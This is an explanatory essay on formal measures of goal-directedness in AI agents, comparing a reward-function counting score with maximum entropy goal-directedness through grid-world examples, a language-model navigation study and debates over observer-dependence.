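Papers from 2025 and 2026 cite Xu and Rivera's measure, but there appears to be no published replication of their experiments. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* objects that measures of this kind don't separate goal-directedness from ability, since an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks skill. Its own measure avoids this problem but requires the goal to be known.

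The closest later experiment also gives the agent a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to find its way to a marked square on a grid. The grids had 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. Arghal and colleagues calculated the shortest routes with a standard search algorithm and checked how often the model's moves were optimal.

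On larger grids and grids with more walls, the model made fewer optimal moves and its moves were less predictable. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't simply favouring a particular direction or layout.

Arghal and colleagues also placed a key in some grids. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one route. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs on these grids and succeeded in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

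The useless key shows how their method differs from counting reward functions. Their method takes the marked square as the only goal, so a detour to the key is a mistake. Counting would also include reward functions that reward getting the key, and a detour may be optimal for some of these. The count can't show whether the model wanted the key or was confused by it, but counting doesn't require assuming from the start that the detour is an error.

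Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone isn't enough, so they also examined the model's activations. They used classifiers to look for particular information, whereas the Llama classifiers only had to recognise a type of training. They recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. After the model had reasoned in text, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the next move.

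Nobody appears to have published a count of reward functions for a current language model, but it would be feasible on a small grid. A seven-by-seven grid has at most 49 squares, so asking the model for its move ten times from each square takes at most 490 queries. The most frequent move in each square gives a policy. With four directions, that policy has to satisfy at most 147 inequalities, which the step-by-step method for normal rewards can handle. Arghal and colleagues' data would not be enough, because they recorded moves only in the squares the model passed through. Testing whether the model has a goal of its own would also require a prompt that doesn't give it one.

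## Reading a high or low score

If a language model's policy on a small grid scored 20 bits above chance, that would show that its choices in different squares fit together in a way that random choices almost never do. It would not show what goal the model has, or whether anything inside the model represents one. A low score is harder to interpret, because lack of a goal is only one of several possible causes.

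### One choice is not evidence

If the rooms-and-exits example had only one room instead of ten, every policy would have G = 1, because each of the four exits is best for a quarter of the reward functions and a random policy also picks each exit a quarter of the time. An exit chosen after careful thought would therefore get the same score as one chosen at random.

This is the right answer because a preference for the chosen exit can explain any single choice, so one choice can't distinguish a preference from an accident. With two rooms, four of the sixteen policies choose the same exit twice, and these have G = 4, or 2 bits. Each further room adds 2 bits for a policy that keeps choosing the same exit, so ten rooms give 18 bits.

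The score measures consistency across situations, and the environment limits how high it can go. A score of 2 bits is the best possible result with two rooms and a poor one with ten. A system that faces only one decision can't score above chance, however purposeful it is.

### Many goals or one

A policy scores high if it is optimal for many reward functions, although we usually think of a goal-directed agent as having one goal. Xu and Rivera defend this choice by arguing that such a policy can generalize, and that to generalize it likely has to choose actions for their consequences. They also link the score to retargetability, an idea from later work by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its goal can lead it to a different outcome. Xu and Rivera suggest that a policy that is optimal for many reward functions tends to be retargetable across many rearrangements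 of the rewards.

The retargetability argument doesn't work as stated, and the reason also weakens the argument from generality. The policy in this framework is a fixed list of actions and never receives the reward function. If the rewards of A and B are swapped, the policy "settle in A" still goes to A, which is now the worst option. The retargetable part is the sampler, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy to match. A large share means only that the same actions are optimal for many reward functions, which depends largely on the environment.

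The earlier candy example shows the problem. Suppose an agent can take candy now or go to a shop and choose one of 99 other treats. Only long-run reward matters, and the rewards for the 100 treats are drawn independently from the same distribution. A policy specifies the agent's first action and which treat it would choose in the shop, so there are 2 × 99 = 198 policies.

Going to the shop for chocolate is optimal when chocolate is the best of the 100 treats, which has probability 1/100, so G = 1.98. Taking the candy is optimal when candy is the best, which also has probability 1/100. But that probability is split among 99 policies, which differ in what the agent would have chosen in the shop, so each has G = 0.02. The candy lover has as definite a goal as the chocolate lover but scores 6.6 bits lower. Sparse rewards, where just one random treat has a positive reward, give the same two scores.

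In the measure's defence, a single decision is weak evidence for candy too. If the agent can start in any of ten rooms, each with one door to the candy and one to the shop, an agent that takes the candy from all ten has G = 10.2 and one that always goes for chocolate has G = 1,014. The gap is still 6.6 bits, but both scores are well above chance. An unpopular goal lowers the score by a fixed number of bits, while each additional consistent choice raises it. So a low score in a small environment is no reason to rule out a narrow goal.

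### Scoring the best single goal

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed, asks how well one utility function predicts what the system does. For a utility function U and a policy π,

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(action | state) − log(1/number of actions) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions, and E_π averages over the situations π leads to. The Boltzmann policy for U, π_β, is the most random policy that achieves a given level of expected utility, so using it requires no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and competence.

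For the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, let the utility be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best β is log 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is the difference, 0.19. The maximum score is 0.69, for a mouse that always goes to the cheese. Both scores use natural logarithms and equal the 0.28 bits and 1 bit given earlier.

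If the goal is unknown, the analyst calculates the score for a whole class of utility functions and keeps the highest. This is the main difference from G, which can be written as an average:

G(π) = average over reward functions R of P(π | R) / P(π | UPS)

Both formulas compare a goal-based prediction with a uniform guess, but G averages over all goals and MEG uses the best one. The table lists both scores for some familiar policies, with every starting state equally likely and MEG in bits per decision.

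| Policy | What can have a reward | log₂ G | MEG | Highest possible MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room, any exit | Exits | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten rooms, all to A | Exits | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten rooms, nine to A, one to B | Exits | −∞ | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ten rooms, five to A, five to B | Exits | −∞ | 1 | 2 |
| Settle in A | States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always stay | States | −∞ | 0 | 1 |
| Always stay | Moves | −3.4 | 1 | 1 |

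Both measures rate sending all ten rooms to A as the most goal-directed of the ten-room policies, and "always stay" as not goal-directed when only states have rewards. MEG falls gradually as more rooms are sent elsewhere, because its model of the agent includes mistakes. A random list of doors has an average MEG of about 0.25 bits. The measures also agree when actions make no difference. If every door leads to the same place, all policies tie, so G is 1 and MEG is 0.

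MEG and G disagree about the single room. MEG's utility function is chosen after the agent picks an exit, without a penalty, so any exit gets the maximum score of 2 bits. Over ten rooms, MEG totals 20 bits. G subtracts the 2 bits needed to specify which exit the agent prefers, so it is 18 bits over ten rooms and 0 in the single room.

G and MEG also differ when moves have rewards. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. G wouldn't help with text either, because it gives every policy a score of 1 there, but it can still separate policies in the two-state example. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem with MEG by letting the utility depend only on other variables, such as states. They mention penalising complex utility functions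 as an alternative.

MEG is the better measure for the candy lover. It gives the maximum score of 1 bit, because a utility function that favours candy predicts the behaviour perfectly and the other 99 treats don't matter.

### Easy goals

Goals that are easy to achieve provide less evidence under either measure. Suppose we know that an agent in the ten-room example cares only about reaching A. Just one of the 4^10 policies always reaches A, so following it provides 20 bits of evidence. If the agent is equally happy with A or B, 2^10 policies are optimal, so following one of them provides only 10 bits.

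MacDermott and colleagues measured this effect in their grid with a cliff. The agent gets +10 in the goal squares, −10 in the cliff squares and −1 elsewhere, and a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. For each length of the goal region, they scored an optimal policy twice, against the true reward and against the best utility function a neural network could find.

| Length of goal region | Against the true reward | Against the best utility function found |
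|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score against the true reward falls by 43% when the goal region grows from one square to two, falls further at three, and rises slightly at four. The other column hardly changes. When the goal region is longer, the optimal policy still heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. MEG is therefore highest for the narrowest goal that fits the behaviour, which may not be the goal the agent was trained on.

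The first row also shows that the search can miss the best utility function. That function should score at least as high as the true reward, but the one the network found scored 34.3, while the true reward scored 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search gives only a lower bound when the utility function is a neural network.

The other experiment shows how much the choice of candidate goals matters. An agent that acted at random one step in ten scored 2.4 against the true reward and 26.1 against the best utility function found. A likely reason is that a Boltzmann policy almost never makes a disastrous mistake, such as stepping off the cliff, while an agent that slips at random makes disastrous and harmless mistakes equally often.

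### Short-sighted agents

A policy might be optimal for many reward functions but pursue only immediate reward, and so matter less for AI risk. Xu and Rivera give what they call a loose argument that such short-sighted policies score low. A short-sighted agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward in some state. This is optimal only if that reward is very high. Many other policies that take the same action there are then optimal too, so each gets only a small share.

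Many policies almost never tie for optimal when every transition has its own continuous reward. Even if one very high reward determines the choice in one state, the other rewards determine the choices in the remaining states, so there is still exactly one optimal policy. Sparse rewards do produce ties, but far-sighted policies also have to share those reward draws.

A better reason to expect lower scores comes from agents that always take the highest immediate reward. If each transition has an independent reward, such an agent's choices in different states are unrelated. Over many reward functions, these agents' policies are distributed like uniformly sampled ones, so their average G is exactly 1. In the two-state example with normal rewards and γ = 0.9, they lose 0.57 bits on average, while agents that plan ahead save 0.29 bits.

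This only holds on average. Three of the four policies in that example score above 1, so a short-sighted agent scores above 1 three times out of four. The exception is "always stay", which has a fraction of 2.4%. It scores low because it stays in the worse state even though a better one is one move away.

A more direct test is to calculate the score at several discount factors. Suppose three states, A, B and C, lie in a row, and in each the agent can stay or move to a neighbour, which gives 12 policies. Each state's reward is drawn uniformly. One policy goes to A from every state. Another differs only in that it stays in C when it starts there, as if reaching A were not worth crossing B.

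| Policy | G at γ = 0.1 | G at γ = 0.5 | G at γ = 0.9 | G at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A from everywhere | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.98 |
| Stay in C, otherwise go to A | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The second policy looks reasonable for an impatient agent and very odd for a patient one, but it would suit a patient agent that likes C almost as much as A. For example, it is optimal with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.95 for C.

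The test works because it assigns rewards to states. If every transition had its own reward, all policies would have G = 1 at γ = 0, and the score could not distinguish them. A high score for near-term goals is also little evidence of long-term ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow, but the reverse does not follow.

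### Same actions, different mechanisms

G depends only on the list of actions, so a planner that works out the route to A and a lookup table that stores the same route get the same score. This is a problem for anyone who thinks having a goal requires some kind of reasoning about it.

Under Dennett's intentional stance, it should not matter whether a system searches or only reacts. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human go players. Without search, the network only reacts to the position on the board, yet it plays at a high level. Describing it mechanically takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

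A planner and a table still behave differently when the environment changes. If the doors in each of the ten rooms are shuffled, the planner will find its way to A again and save another 18 bits. The table will open the same doors as before, which now lead to random exits, and the chance that all ten rooms lead to the same exit is one in 262,144. Scoring a system in several altered environments therefore distinguishes a planner from a table without examining its internals. Arghal and colleagues note that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must be optimal and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the observer must see everything and be able to design those environments.

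Another option is to examine the mechanism. Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) starts from a system with internal states and a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. It checks whether the internal states behave like beliefs about the hidden part, and whether the actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. This test is stricter than G and requires a full description of how the system works.

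Such a description is rarely available for neural networks. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's raw weights, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways, though they allow that the classifier may have been inadequate. The result covers only raw weights, and Arghal and colleagues did recover a rough map and parts of plans from a language model's activations.

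A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. According to *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, an agent that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still be fully goal-directed if it does its best with the ability it has. Its mistakes still lower G, and a tolerance only partly corrects for that.

### Does the score depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse going after a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each extra condition defines a slightly different goal, and the behaviour may fit all of them.

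G depends on which outcomes the analyst treats as the same. Suppose that exit A in the ten-room example is really two doors side by side, and the agent uses the left one from five rooms and the right one from the other five. Treating the doors as one exit gives a score of 18 bits. If each door has its own independent reward, the fraction is zero, because the agent's choices are optimal only when the two rewards are exactly equal. Giving similar exits correlated rewards would reduce this difference, but the analyst would still have to decide which exits are similar.

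Rajcic and Søgaard's second objection concerns other agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the first mouse's best move depends on what the second will do, which depends on what the second expects the first to do. G needs fixed transition probabilities, so an analyst can treat the second mouse as part of the environment if it follows a fixed rule, but not if it adapts to the first.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, accept that the answer depends on the observer and build on it. They argue that anyone who calls a system an agent must first choose a reference frame, which consists of four commitments:

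- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which causal variables decide whether its actions are its own
- which goals count as meaningful
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting

Their example is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. It fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees" perfectly, and only the third commitment can exclude that goal as meaningless. For G, the distribution of reward functions plays this role. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest predictive power as one possible criterion.

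*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, not of the system, and looks for agency in how a system processes information instead. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the general worry about observer-dependence by arguing that a formal measure at least makes the interpretation explicit, because it names the candidate goals. It adds that such a measure shows only that behaviour fits some goal, not that this goal is the agent's own.

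That reply is correct but incomplete. Once two analysts agree on the environment, the discount factor, the reward distribution, the baseline and the tolerance, the score is a mathematical fact about the policy, and they will get the same number. But they can't settle by calculation which distribution to use. The speed of a train also depends on the frame of reference, but physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames. G has no such rule for converting scores between reward distributions, so the only remedy is to compute the score under several distributions and see which conclusions hold. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to this position. They don't object to using the measures as practical tools, provided that people state the modelling assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

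### What to report with a score

| Report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The list of states and actions, and what the analyst merged | A finer or coarser description can change the score completely |
| The discount factor, kind of reward, distribution, baseline and tolerance | The score has no meaning without them |
| The score in bits and the highest score possible in that environment | 2 bits is perfect with two rooms and poor with ten |
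| An example of a reward function that makes the policy optimal | Readers can judge whether the goal is plausible |
| MEG for the same outcomes, especially if the score is low | A narrow goal can have a low G and a high MEG |
| Scores at a low and a high discount factor | A large drop may indicate short sight |
| Scores after changes to the environment | A stored routine fails where a planner adapts |
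| The estimation method and its error | A fraction of zero may only mean too few samples |

For the ten-room policy, the main result could read: "With independent uniform rewards on the four exits and no tolerance for mistakes, the policy saves 18 bits over random choice, the maximum possible here. It is optimal whenever exit A has the highest reward. It also saved 18 bits in each of five environments with shuffled doors."
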